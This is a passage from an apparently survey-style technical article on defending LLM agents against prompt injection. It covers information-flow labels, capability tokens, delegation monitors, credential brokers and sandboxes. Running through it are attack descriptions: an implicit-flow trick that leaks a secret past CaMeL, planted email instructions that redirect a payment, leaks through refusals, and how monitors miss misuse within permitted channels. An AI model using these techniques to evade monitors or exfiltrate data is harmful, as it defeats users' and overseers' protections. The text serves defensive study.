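if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

If the balance is above 10,000, the third line sets `tmp` to false and the interpreter tags it as secret. The fourth line then has no effect, so `rich` stays true and never gets a secret tag. The interpreter therefore allows the last line and sends the email. Otherwise, the fourth line sets `rich` to false and no email goes out. The outsider learns whether the balance is above 10,000 from whether an email arrives.

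This decades-old trick works because the interpreter tags a variable only when the program assigns to it. To detect the leak, the interpreter would have to account for what the fourth line would have done with a lower balance.

The other gap is in the ordinary Python loop that runs CaMeL's interpreter. The loop retries after a failure and doesn't track tags. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so one attempt can reveal one bit, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret.

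A stranger's email can't add these five lines to a CaMeL program, because the planning model never reads the email. The leaks matter more if the planning model is faulty or malicious. They also show why a proof is useful. CaMeL has no theorem stating that its tracking works, and the DeepMind team called formalising it a "crucial direction" for further work.

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language with such a theorem. Every value has a label, and so does each conversation with a model. A conversation's label covers everything the program has sent in it. They proved a version of *noninterference*, which means that secret data can't affect what an observer of public data sees. Their version doesn't count what the observer learns from whether the program finishes.

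A computer checked the proof, which covers the interpreter that actually calls the model. Developers must use a command called `endorse` to treat untrusted data as trusted, so a reviewer can find every exception. Garby and colleagues also built an agent in LLMbda. With its checks always on, the agent completed about as many AgentDojo banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The theorem can't guarantee that a developer has labelled the data correctly or endorsed only data that deserves to be trusted.

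### Labels on the conversation

CaMeL's planning model has to write the whole program before it sees any data, which is awkward when the right tool depends on what an email says. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, by Microsoft researchers Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), describes FIDES, which keeps the ordinary loop in which the model chooses a call, sees the result and chooses again.

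FIDES gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trustworthy and one for who may read it. The conversation has labels too. In the simplest version of the idea, each new message updates the conversation's label:

$$\ell_{\text{new}} = \ell_{\text{old}} \sqcup \ell_{\text{message}}$$

The symbol $\sqcup$ combines two labels into one that keeps the restrictions of both. Combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data. If the owner and her bookkeeper may read one document, and the owner and Harlow may read another, only the owner may read text based on both.

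This version is safe but nearly useless for paying invoices. Once the assistant reads Harlow's email, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and so does every call the model proposes afterward. A policy that requires trusted calls would then block any payment.

FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text out of the conversation:

1. The assistant calls `read_mail`. FIDES stores the untrusted parts of the result in variables and shows the model only their names. Trusted parts, which might include the date, remain visible.
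2. The model can pass a variable to another tool without reading it. It can also ask a quarantined model a question about the contents, and FIDES stores the answer in another variable.
3. If the model needs to see an answer to decide what to do next, it can ask to inspect the variable. The conversation then takes on that variable's label.
4. Before each call, FIDES compares the labels with the policy.

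Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first allows a call with real consequences only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The second allows data to leave only if everyone who will receive it is permitted to read it. A developer can also write a looser rule, such as one that requires a message's recipient to be trusted but accepts untrusted text in its body.

FIDES can also label an answer by how much information it can carry. If the quarantined model may answer only yes or no, an attacker who controls the answer can pass on only one bit of information. A policy could let the assistant act on the answer to "Does this email contain an invoice?" but not on an account number, which is free text.

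An answer could also be a choice from a fixed list. If the quarantined model had to choose from the owner's confirmed suppliers, the planted sentence could at worst redirect the payment to another of her suppliers, because the thief wouldn't be on the list. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed it.

With GPT-4o, attackers succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES without its policy checks, and not at all with the checks on. These counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues considered harmless or wrongly scored, including attacks that changed the agent's text but not which tools it called. A user who relies on a summary might well consider a false one harmful.

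The researchers also labelled a field as untrusted whenever any AgentDojo attack used it. This is a fair way to test whether the checks work, but the developer of a real assistant has no list of future attacks to label from.

The table shows the percentage of users' tasks that each GPT-4o agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
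| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES without checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding untrusted text lets the agent complete some tasks that the labels would otherwise prevent, but FIDES with checks still completes only about half the banking tasks. Many of those tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or making unnecessary calls.

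A better model should fix the second kind of failure, but it still won't be able to complete a task that the policy forbids. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES without checks completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than an ordinary agent. With checks on, FIDES's average lead over an ordinary agent was 16% with o1, up from 8% with GPT-4o.

FIDES guarantees something weaker than noninterference, called *explicit secrecy*. Let $g$ stand for the effect of the particular sequence of tool calls that a run made, and write $d_1 =_L d_2$ when two sets of stored data have the same public parts. Then

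$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

Once the sequence of calls is fixed, changing the secret data doesn't change anything public. The secret data may still influence which calls the agent makes. If the assistant pays Harlow early whenever the owner's balance is high, the early payment reveals something about her balance.

Costa and colleagues chose this guarantee because noninterference would forbid almost any public action after the agent had read something secret. Garby and colleagues accept that such compromises are defensible, but object that a reviewer looking at a particular run can't tell an intended exception from a leak.

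### A compiler that rejects leaks

A compiler can examine a program before it runs, including the branches that a given run would skip. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this to protect secrets in a system called TACIT. The agent writes programs in a restricted form of the language Scala, and the compiler checks each one before it runs.

TACIT uses "capability" in a sense close to Dennis and Van Horn's. A program can write to a file or use the network only through a variable that gives it permission. The compiler also records in each function's type which capabilities the function uses. A function that uses none is *pure*, meaning it can compute a result but can't affect anything outside itself.

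Secret data arrives in a wrapper called `Classified`. Suppose the owner's customer list is in one:

```
val customers: Classified[String] = readClassified("customers.txt")

customers.map(list => list.toUpperCase)                // accepted
customers.map(list => { mail.send(list); list })       // rejected
```

The `map` operation applies a function to the contents and wraps the result again, but it accepts only pure functions. The function in the last line uses the capability `mail`, so the compiler rejects it and no part of the program runs. The agent's code has no other way to reach the contents, because unwrapping them requires a capability that the agent never gets.

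Garby and colleagues' five-line trick fails here too. The program can test a secret balance only inside `map`, where it cannot send an email. It could still signal the answer by running longer in one case than in the other, a covert channel that Odersky and colleagues exclude from their guarantee.

If the agent prints a wrapped value, the owner sees the contents on her screen while the agent's model receives only asterisks. To summarise a secret document, the program can pass it to a separate trusted model, and the summary comes back wrapped. TACIT therefore accounts for the possibility that the agent's model is malicious.

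In exchange, the owner has to trust the compiler, the library that provides the capabilities, and the software that runs the program. The library is only about 1,000 lines long, but the Scala compiler is much too large to meet Anderson's requirement of complete testing. Odersky and colleagues cite machine-checked proofs for the core of the type system, but they don't yet have a proof that the restricted language provides the protection they want.

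Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 were tested on a project containing secret files. Each went through 120 trials with planted instructions and 11 in which the user asked for secrets directly or by deception. Neither revealed anything when the secrets were wrapped. Without the wrapper, Sonnet revealed secrets in two trials and MiniMax in 11.

The perfect score follows from the design, since a wrapped secret never reaches the model, so the results on usefulness are more informative. With the secrets wrapped, Sonnet completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks and MiniMax 90.0%. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, three models did slightly better when they wrote Scala than when they made ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real programming problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% with ordinary tool calls.

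TACIT's wrapper protects secrets, but the thief in the Harlow example isn't trying to steal one. If the program has a capability to pay anybody, the compiler will accept a payment to the account ending in 9082 because the types are correct. Preventing the theft would require a capability that allows payments only to Harlow's real account.

Members of the same group in Lausanne took the idea further in *LACUNA*. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, let a program ask a model to write one of its parts while it is running. The program states what type of result it needs, and the compiler checks the model's code against that. Here is a short example:

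```
var balance: Int = 100
agent[Int]("subtract 50 and return the new balance")

// The model writes:
//   balance -= 50
//   s"remaining: $balance"
```

The program requires a whole number (`Int`), but the model's last line produces text. The compiler rejects both lines, so `balance` is still 100. The model gets the error message and can try again. Without this check, the first line would have changed the balance before the second failed. The same check prevents a payment agent from paying an invoice and then stopping because of a type error in the code that records the payment.

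This approach had a clearer drawback. On 392 tasks from τ²-bench, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues describe these results as on par, which understates a gap of 14 percentage points.

### What a refusal reveals

Blocking a call doesn't always end an attack. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that tries to read a protected salary record. The monitor refuses, so the agent receives no protected data, but it may still learn from the refusal that the record exists, or even what kind of record it is. A planted instruction may then get the agent to pass this on in a later message. A system that tracks only the data returned by successful calls can't tag this information, because the blocked call returned no data.

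This is a form of Lampson's covert channel in which the agent's memory of the refusal is the storage. One refusal usually reveals little, but a long series can reveal which resources exist and which ones the monitor protects.

Chinaei's *Agentic Reference Monitor* records provenance in a graph that links each call to the data it used. When the monitor refuses a call, it adds the refusal to the graph and links it to the agent's next call. If a chain of links leads from a refusal to a call that would send data out, the monitor can block that call.

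The link is a guess, because nobody can tell from outside the model whether the refusal influenced its next step. The monitor will sometimes block an unrelated call that follows a refusal. It may also miss an influence that shows up only later, but linking a refusal to every later call would stop much legitimate work.

Chinaei tested the monitor on three scenarios. It blocked the attack in each one, while a simpler provenance tracker missed all three attacks. Each check took less than a millisecond. But three scenarios built to illustrate the problem don't measure how often the monitor would interfere with ordinary work.

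A simpler precaution would be to use the same wording for every refusal. Progent and Conseca instead give the model a reason for the refusal, which helps it recover but may also help an attacker.

### Security compared with an agent that never obeys

Noninterference is too strict for many useful assistants. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives an example in which Alice wants her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who emails to request a meeting. Strangers then learn private information, as she intends. A better definition of security would count only the leaks that prompt injection adds.

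Dongol compares the real agent with an imaginary *reference agent*. Both follow the same plan, which a trusted planner fixed before reading anything untrusted, and both run under the same monitor. But the reference agent's model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The real agent has *relative security* if each of its leaks is also a leak of the reference agent.

Let $A(s,m)$ be what the attacker observes when the real agent has private data $s$ and the attacker sends message $m$. Let $R(s,m)$ be the same for the reference agent. In simplified form, the definition requires that, for any two possible values $s_1$ and $s_2$ of the private data,

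$$\big(\exists m:\ A(s_1,m) \neq A(s_2,m)\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \big(\exists m':\ R(s_1,m') \neq R(s_2,m')\big)$$

If some message lets the attacker tell the two values apart through the real agent, some message must let him do so through the reference agent.

Suppose an attacker, instead of requesting a meeting, emails an instruction to send the calendar, and the assistant obeys. Relative security allows this, because the attacker could have got the calendar by requesting a meeting. It doesn't allow the assistant to also send Alice's password-reset code, because no email would make the reference agent do that. Relative security partly resembles Rajani and colleagues' definition of a confused-deputy attack, which depends on whether the attacker could have achieved the same result without help.

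Dongol's main theorem is about a *fence*, a rule by which the monitor withdraws tools partway through a task. By the theorem, any plan has relative security if, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently revokes every tool that a planted instruction could call. The theorem assumes that each planted instruction causes a single call, and that neither secrets nor the monitor's replies affect when the model obeys. The attacker may see the contents and order of the agent's messages but not their exact timing.

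The fence has to come before the first untrusted text. If the agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then loses its ability to send messages, an instruction planted in the email can make it send the secret before the fence takes effect. Putting the fence between the email and the secret isn't enough, because the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session.

Such a fence would stop the owner's assistant from paying for anything after it had opened Harlow's email. This doesn't violate the definition, since the reference agent runs under the same monitor and can't pay either. Dongol points out that even a monitor that refuses every call has relative security, so developers have to test usefulness separately.

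Approvals let an agent act after reading untrusted text, but an approval that is too broad can be misused. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, and the monitor then allows one message with any contents. A planted instruction can make the agent use that approval to send private data instead of Alice's reply.

If Alice approves the exact reply instead, the monitor blocks any message with other contents. A small leak remains if the planted instruction is to send the private data and that data happens to be identical to the approved reply. The monitor then allows the planted call, and the reply leaves one step early. An attacker can learn that the two match from the timing of the messages, but not from their contents alone.

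Dongol proved or refuted relative security for 25 small example agents, with all the results checked by a proof assistant in about 31,600 lines of formal work. The work leaves out agents that choose every step as they go, including the owner's original assistant, because without a fixed plan there is no reference agent to compare them with. It also leaves out attacks that make an agent act without leaking anything. A thief learns nothing about the owner's private data from a payment of 480 euros to the account ending in 9082, so an agent could make that payment and still have relative security.

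## 2026: capabilities issued for one task and passed between agents

Provenance labels can stop an agent from using certain data in a particular call, but they don't reduce the authority its software holds. Several designs from 2026 replace long-lived credentials, such as the business owner's bank token, with capabilities for a single task or call. Some also let an agent pass a weaker capability to another agent helping it.

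### A token for each call

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system for agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between agents and tools. A *wrapper* around MCP intercepts every call the model generates and submits it to a *policy engine*, which issues a token if the call is allowed. A separate *gateway* checks the token before the call reaches the tool.

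The developer writes the policy in advance. Here is AgentCap's sample rule for sending money, adapted to the owner's assistant:

```
grant make_payment {
  resource:      "bank_account/transfers"
  intent:        [pay_bill, send_payment]
  requires:      [read_mail]
  bound_params:  [account]
  trust:         >= 0.8
  budget:        1
  ttl:           30s
}
```

Along with each call, the model declares an intent, such as `pay_bill`. The engine issues a token only if all of these are true:

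1. AgentCap has not suspended the agent.
2. The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
3. Protected arguments, here the account number, come from an acceptable source.
4. The policy allows the declared intent for this tool.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds valid tokens for the tools that must come first, here `read_mail`.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination, such as access to customer records and a way to send them out.

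The declared intent doesn't protect against the planted sentence in Harlow's email, because the model sets the intent, and a model that is about to pay a thief would also declare `pay_bill`. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao use the declaration to stop an agent from getting a token for one purpose and using it for another, not as evidence of good behaviour.

The policy marks the owner's request and selected fields from her company's own applications as trusted, and free text such as an email as untrusted. AgentCap refuses a payment if the account number appears only in untrusted text. Like CaMeL's tags, this check blocks both account numbers in Harlow's email. Harlow gets paid only if the assistant also finds its number in a trusted source, such as the accountants' list of confirmed suppliers.

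When the checks succeed, the engine signs a token that names the agent, session, action, resource and intent. Under the rule above, the token expires after 30 seconds and works for one call. The gateway checks that the signature is valid and that the token has calls left and has not expired or been revoked. It also checks that the right agent is presenting the token and that the token matches the requested action and resource.

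The token doesn't contain the payee or the amount. The gateway therefore relies on the wrapper to forward the same arguments that the engine checked, and a budget of one call allows one payment of any size. *tool_use Is Not invoke()* (Das, 2026) proposes tying each single-use permission to a hash of the arguments, so that changing one digit of the account number would invalidate the permission. Das is an independent inventor and the proposal is an early draft, but the idea is sound. The hash ensures that only the call the monitor approved can run, though the monitor may still approve a call it should have refused.

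AgentCap also keeps a trust score $t$ for each agent. With the default settings, the score starts at 0.8 and changes like this:

$$t' = 0.7\,t \ \text{ after a refusal or other anomaly}, \qquad t' = t + 0.01\,(1-t) \ \text{ after a normal outcome}$$

An agent loses permission to change anything after two anomalies in a row, and AgentCap suspends it after a third. This contains an agent that keeps probing for gaps in the policy, but it could also stop the owner from paying her bills. Under the sample rule, an agent needs a score of at least 0.8 to send money. If the planted sentence leads the assistant to propose paying the thief, the refusal cuts its score to 0.56. By the formula, the assistant would then need 79 normal outcomes before it could pay anybody, including Harlow.

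### How AgentCap performed

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacks from a later version of AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions. The table gives percentages.

| | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with AgentCap | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | 45.6 | 5.1 | 33.2 | 0 |
| AgentDojo: users' tasks completed under attack | 73.6 | 74.9 | 75.7 | 75.0 |
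| InjecAgent: attacks that succeeded | 23.2 | 8.6 | 12.0 | 0 |
| InjecAgent: users' tasks completed under attack | 74.1 | 62.2 | 73.0 | 65.4 |

When nobody was attacking, AgentCap reduced the share of tasks completed by between 3.1 and 11.7 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark.

Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o exploited gaps in the policies, such as arguments that nobody had marked as protected. Others aimed only to change what the agent told its user, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. GPT-5.4 presumably faced the same gaps, so the model itself probably contributed to its two zeros, along with AgentCap.

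The researchers wrote AgentCap's policies from the tools' descriptions and the benchmarks' own user tasks, and froze them before the tests. The policies contained no rules about particular attacks, so the tests were fair to the attacker, but a real developer doesn't know in advance everything users will ask for. Seeing the tasks beforehand also gave AgentCap an advantage over Progent, whose policies GPT-4o had to write during the run. With GPT-4o under attack on AgentDojo, AgentCap completed 74.9% of tasks and Progent 59.6%, each in a single run.

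The system includes a program that looks for mistakes in a policy before anyone uses it. In a sample customer-service policy, it found that no agent could ever delete a customer, because the rules required the agent to hold a second capability and also forbade holding the two together. The program also lists pairs of capabilities that would let an agent read sensitive data and send it out. A person could easily miss such interactions in a long policy. Every check that the researchers timed took less than 0.2 milliseconds.

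### Passing on part of a capability

A developer may split a job among several agents. The owner's assistant might become a *coordinator*, which reads her requests and delegates payments to a *sub-agent* that does nothing else. If the coordinator lends the sub-agent its credential, the sub-agent can do everything the coordinator can.

AgentCap lets one agent delegate a token to another in the same session. The new token must cover the same action and resource as the original, can't allow more calls or last longer, and must permit fewer further delegations. The gateway checks the chain of signatures back to the token that the policy engine issued. Because the resource can't change, a coordinator with permission to pay anybody can't delegate permission to pay only Harlow.

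Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, describe a reference monitor that can narrow more than this. It keeps all capabilities in its own table, much as Dennis and Van Horn's supervisor kept C-lists, and it has four operations:

- **Mint** creates the first capability for a task, using a policy that the user or her organisation has confirmed.
- **Delegate** creates a capability for another agent from an existing one.
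- **Authorise** allows or refuses a proposed action.
- **Revoke** cancels a capability and every capability derived from it.

Each capability has a holder, a purpose, a set $L$ of data labels, a set $O$ of operations, a set $S$ of destinations and a number $d$, which limits further delegation. An agent can create a child capability $c$ from a parent $p$ only if

$$\text{purpose}_c \preceq \text{purpose}_p,\quad L_c \subseteq L_p,\quad O_c \subseteq O_p,\quad S_c \subseteq S_p,\quad d_c < d_p$$

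The symbol $\preceq$ means "is the same as or part of", so `invoices/harlow` is within `invoices`. The child can't have a label, operation or destination that its parent lacks.

DelegateGuard was designed for moving data and has no field for money, but a spending limit could work in the same way. With one added, the invoice might need these two capabilities:

| | Coordinator | Payment sub-agent |
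|---|---|---|
| Purpose | `invoices` | `invoices/harlow` |
| Data | invoices, supplier list | invoices |
| Operations | read, pay, delegate | pay |
| Destinations | all confirmed suppliers' accounts | Harlow's account, ending in 4417 |
| Further delegation | one level | none |
| Spending limit (added) | 2,000 euros | 480 euros |

The chain would then work like this:

1. The owner asks for the invoice to be paid. Trusted software mints the coordinator's capability, taking the accounts from the accountants' list.
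2. The coordinator reads Harlow's email. If the planted sentence makes it request a sub-agent that can pay the account ending in 9082, the monitor refuses, because that account isn't among the coordinator's own destinations.
3. The coordinator requests the capability in the right-hand column, and the monitor creates it.
4. The sub-agent proposes a payment of 480 euros to Harlow. The monitor checks the holder, purpose, data, operation, destination and amount, and confirms that both capabilities are still active. Then the payment runs.
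5. If the owner cancels the task before step 4, the monitor revokes the coordinator's capability and with it the sub-agent's. A sub-agent that was waiting in a queue can no longer pay.

The thief fails at step 2 only because the coordinator was limited from the start to paying a list of confirmed accounts. If the coordinator had been allowed to pay anybody, it could have created a sub-agent that pays only the account ending in 9082. That would count as narrowing the permission, as it does in Progent.

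A spending limit also needs more than this rule. If the coordinator created ten sub-agents with 480 euros each, every sub-agent's limit would be below the coordinator's 2,000 euros, but together they could spend 4,800. To prevent this, the monitor has to deduct each sub-agent's allowance from that of the agent that created it, or keep one running total for the whole task. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) takes a similar approach, in which each risky action uses up part of a shared reserve. That reserve is measured in estimated losses, though, so it isn't quite a limit on spending.

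### How DelegateGuard performed

Tran-Truong and colleagues built 45 attacks on five office workflows, such as summarising a contract and scheduling a meeting. Each attack tried to send data to an outside address, create a sub-agent with extra authority, or act after the user had cancelled the task. DelegateGuard blocked every attack and allowed all 45 matching harmless tasks. The researchers point out that any correct implementation of the rules would get this result.

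Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, followed the planted instructions in 42 and 44 of these cases, respectively. Leading models in 2026 would probably resist far more often, but the monitor doesn't depend on their resistance.

A set of 26 harder attacks was more informative. Most stayed within the agent's authority, for example by hiding the label on a secret or passing the secret to another agent through shared memory. The last column of the table comes from a separate test in which an agent tried to finish its job after the user had cancelled it.

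| Defence | Leaks, out of 26 attacks | Harmless tasks blocked, out of 5 | Actions allowed after cancellation, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 | 5 |
| List of permitted destinations | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Labels on data | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Scan of outgoing text for the secret | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 | 0 |

DelegateGuard leaked as often as a plain list of permitted destinations, which is much simpler to build. Its advantages were that it stopped agents from acting after cancellation and refused all five attempts to send the wrong data to a permitted destination, which the list allowed.

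The monitor also enforces the first capability as written, even if it permits too much. When the researchers added one outside web address to that capability, as a developer might for convenience, 30 of the 45 original attacks succeeded.

### Taking permission back when the job is done

Cancelling a capability protects the owner only if something prompts the cancellation, and people seldom withdraw permissions they no longer need. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a monitor for coding agents that withdraws permissions automatically.

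In one of the examples, a user asks an agent to add a timeout setting to a program. The agent starts with access to one source file and its tests. It later finds that it has to change a second file:

1. The agent asks for access to the second file. The task's rules, written beforehand, allow this request.
2. PORTICO gives the agent a *handle*, a reference that works only for that file and only for now.
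3. The agent uses the handle to read and edit the file.
4. PORTICO runs the tests, and they pass. It cancels the handle and removes it from the options the model sees.
5. If the agent tries the old handle again, PORTICO refuses.

The permission ends when a trusted event occurs, such as a test that PORTICO ran itself or a decision by an authenticated person. The model can't end or extend the permission by stating that it has finished or needs more time. For the Harlow invoice, the natural event would be the bank's confirmation of the payment.

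Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. In ten runs where the agent tried to reread a file after finishing with it, PORTICO refused every time and the other version allowed it every time. In six tests that tried to write through an old handle, PORTICO allowed none and the other version allowed all six. These results mainly confirm that the software works as designed.

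PORTICO's effect on task completion is less predictable. On a set of coding tasks that often required extra files, the agent completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 of 185 with a fixed list of permissions. In supplementary tests on real software projects, it succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model with PORTICO, and in all 42 when permissions stayed open for the whole task. Some failures happened because a permission closed too early and the agent had no approved way to get it back. Users whose agents stop partway through a task might well turn PORTICO off.

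A permission can end while a call is in transit, so the monitor has to check the handle again immediately before the call takes effect. Cancelling a handle doesn't remove anything from the model's context, so an agent that has read a secret file can still repeat its contents after losing access.

### Credentials that an agent can use but not read

An agent that can read its own password or key can be talked into revealing it. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, therefore keep the secret in a separate program on the same computer, called a *broker*. The agent gets only a handle:

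1. The agent tells the broker which secret it needs, which server it wants to reach, and what kind of request it will make.
2. The broker checks its policy and returns a handle with an expiry time and a limit on the number of uses. The handle works only in that session.
3. The agent sends the handle back with the contents of its request.
4. The broker rejects repeated or expired messages. It checks the server's address and the format of the request, adds the secret, and sends the request itself.
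5. The broker removes any credentials from the reply before the agent sees it.

The handle is like the entry number in a C-list, which is useless to anyone with a different list. For SSH, which runs commands on remote computers, the broker also checks the remote machine's cryptographic identity, in case an attacker has redirected the connection.

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent the secret directly. In trials with prompts designed to make the agent reveal a key for a web service, both of these systems leaked it every time and CapSeal never did. None of the three leaked an SSH key, and none let the agent use a credential for a forbidden request, so those tests show no advantage for CapSeal. CapSeal's broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request. It does not protect against an attacker with full control of the computer it runs on.

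Like DPoP, a broker doesn't stop the invoice attack by itself. If its policy allows any payee, it will add the owner's token to a payment to the thief.

### Identifying agents and the people they act for

All these designs depend on knowing which agent is making a request and for whom. Anderson assumed that users would be positively identified. That assumption suited people who logged in at a terminal, ran programs and logged out, but it fits agents less well in several ways.

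One agent may work for several people. Suppose the owner and her bookkeeper share the assistant, and only the owner may authorise payments. A login can show which of them started a conversation, but if the assistant carries notes from one conversation into another, the bookkeeper's text may influence a payment the assistant makes with the owner's authority. AgentCap limits this by making its tokens useless outside the session they came from. Agents may still exchange messages, but a message gives the receiving agent no new permissions.

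An agent may also create sub-agents that exist for a few seconds, and nobody logs in as them. The bank needs to know that a request came from the payment sub-agent, that the coordinator created it, and that both act for the owner. Finally, an agent may keep working overnight, when the owner has logged out and can't confirm anything.

MCP's authorisation rules deal with only part of this. According to Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, the November 2025 revision uses OAuth to control which clients may connect to a server and ties tokens to the resource they are for, but doesn't standardise checks on a call's intent or on where its arguments came from. Das compares an open MCP session to a bearer token, because the client can make any call the server accepts. A bank that followed these rules would know that the owner's assistant had connected properly, but not whether she wanted to pay the account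 ending in 9082.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has received a number of proposals about agents. Anyone can submit one as an *Internet-Draft*, which expires after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. The most advanced of those discussed here began as a draft by engineers from OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business, Okta and other companies. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, treat an agent as a *workload*, meaning a running piece of software that needs an identity of its own. They recommend that:

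- each agent have exactly one identifier, with a cryptographic credential to prove it;
- credentials expire, preferably soon, and the system renew them automatically;
- developers avoid fixed API keys, which work for anyone who has a copy and don't identify the agent;
- the language model never have access to credentials;
- a service take the user into account when it decides on a request, and record her in its logs.

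They build on existing standards, including OAuth token exchange, and define no new protocol. A service can identify the agent and the user separately, which helps with agents that serve several people. This helps less with an agent that runs overnight. Automatic renewal means a stolen credential soon stops working, but the agent can keep getting new ones after its task has ended. Something like PORTICO's trusted events would still have to end its authority.

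By 9 September 2026, an IETF working group on workload identity had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the proposal. The text may still change a great deal, and it may never become a standard.

Another draft, *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), adapts the same framework to companies that run many agents for each customer. Each agent gets an identifier that can't be reused for another agent, so a new agent can't accidentally inherit an old one's permissions. Carleton works at Anthropic.

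*OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) uses token exchange to give an agent a narrower token, and ties that token to a key so that a copy is useless without the key. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Zhu, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) combines evidence of the user's consent with delegation through several agents. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) adds fields to a token for the agent's task, the chain of delegation and any required human oversight. These fields could at least let the owner's bank see that a payment request came from a sub-agent and who had created that sub-agent.

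Many such drafts lapse, including *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025), which proposed a way for a user to authorise an agent to act on her behalf and expired in February 2026. As of October 2026, a developer who wants to pass authority between agents at different companies can therefore choose from several overlapping proposals, but none is a finished standard.

### Misuse within a token's limits

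DelegateGuard's remaining leaks all went through a channel the agent had permission to use. In one workflow, an agent reviews code and posts a comment that outsiders can read. A planted instruction can get it to put a secret in the comment. Tran-Truong and colleagues ran a longer test with Qwen2.5-7B in which agents exchanged messages and could try again after a refusal. Attacks leaked data in 38 of 45 runs with no defence and in 9 of 45 with DelegateGuard, all nine in the code-review workflow.

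They also proved that a monitor of this type can't avoid such leaks. Suppose it bases its decisions on the holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of delegation, and ignores the contents and length of the message. If it allows a harmless comment, it must also allow an otherwise identical comment that contains a secret, because it can't distinguish the two. Anyone who can read the comment then has the secret. The proof takes only a few lines, and the same reasoning applies to any token whose conditions don't cover a message's contents.

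Payments have this weakness too, since a bank transfer includes a reference that the recipient can read. The sub-agent's capability lets it pay Harlow 480 euros with any reference, so an attacker who can see Harlow's bank statements could get the sub-agent to write a customer's details there. The owner could restrict the reference to a fixed format. For public comments and emails, Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend adding a separate check on the contents and requiring explicit approval before anything secret goes out. But the text scanner they tested blocked four of five harmless tasks, so a usable check would have to be much more selective.

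The purpose written in a capability doesn't ensure that a payment is legitimate either, because the agent states the purpose of each action and the monitor can only compare that statement with the one in its table. Suppose Harlow itself bills the owner 480 euros for brochures it never printed. The account is on the accountants' list, the amount is within the limit, and the sub-agent's stated purpose is to pay Harlow's invoice, so the monitor allows the payment.

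## 2025 to 2026: agents with a shell and a network connection

The monitors described so far mostly check calls to tools a developer has defined, such as `make_payment`. Coding agents usually also have a *shell*, a tool that runs any command a person could type at the computer. A shell saves developers from writing a separate tool for every job, but it also puts the agent in nearly the same position as Anderson's malicious user.

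### What a check on the command misses

Suppose the business owner gives her assistant a shell and asks it to total the year's invoices. The model writes a short program and then proposes this call:

```
run_shell("python3 totals.py")
```

A monitor like Progent can check the tool's name and match the command against a pattern. But the command's effect depends on `totals.py`, which the assistant wrote a minute earlier, perhaps after reading a planted instruction. The program might add up the invoices, but it might also find the owner's bank token on the disk and send a payment request straight to the bank. The monitor would then have no `make_payment` call to check, so the system would not always invoke it. If the program could also edit the monitor's policy file, the monitor wouldn't be tamper-proof either.

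Reading a program before running it helps only partly, because no general method can predict everything a program will do from its text. A list of permitted commands can also allow more than it appears to. A rule that allows any `python3` command allows almost anything, much as leaving FORTRAN on GCOS III let its penetrators run their own instructions.

Developers therefore enforce limits at points that every program must go through. A program can open a file or a network connection only through the operating system, which can block the request. A *virtual machine*, software that imitates a separate computer, can contain the agent and everything it runs. A *network proxy*, which relays connections, can block those to unapproved sites. An environment that limits a running program in these ways is called a *sandbox*.

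These lower layers have less information about the task, the same drawback Errico pointed out about checks in the kernel. A proxy that allows encrypted traffic to the bank can't distinguish a payment to Harlow from one to the thief.

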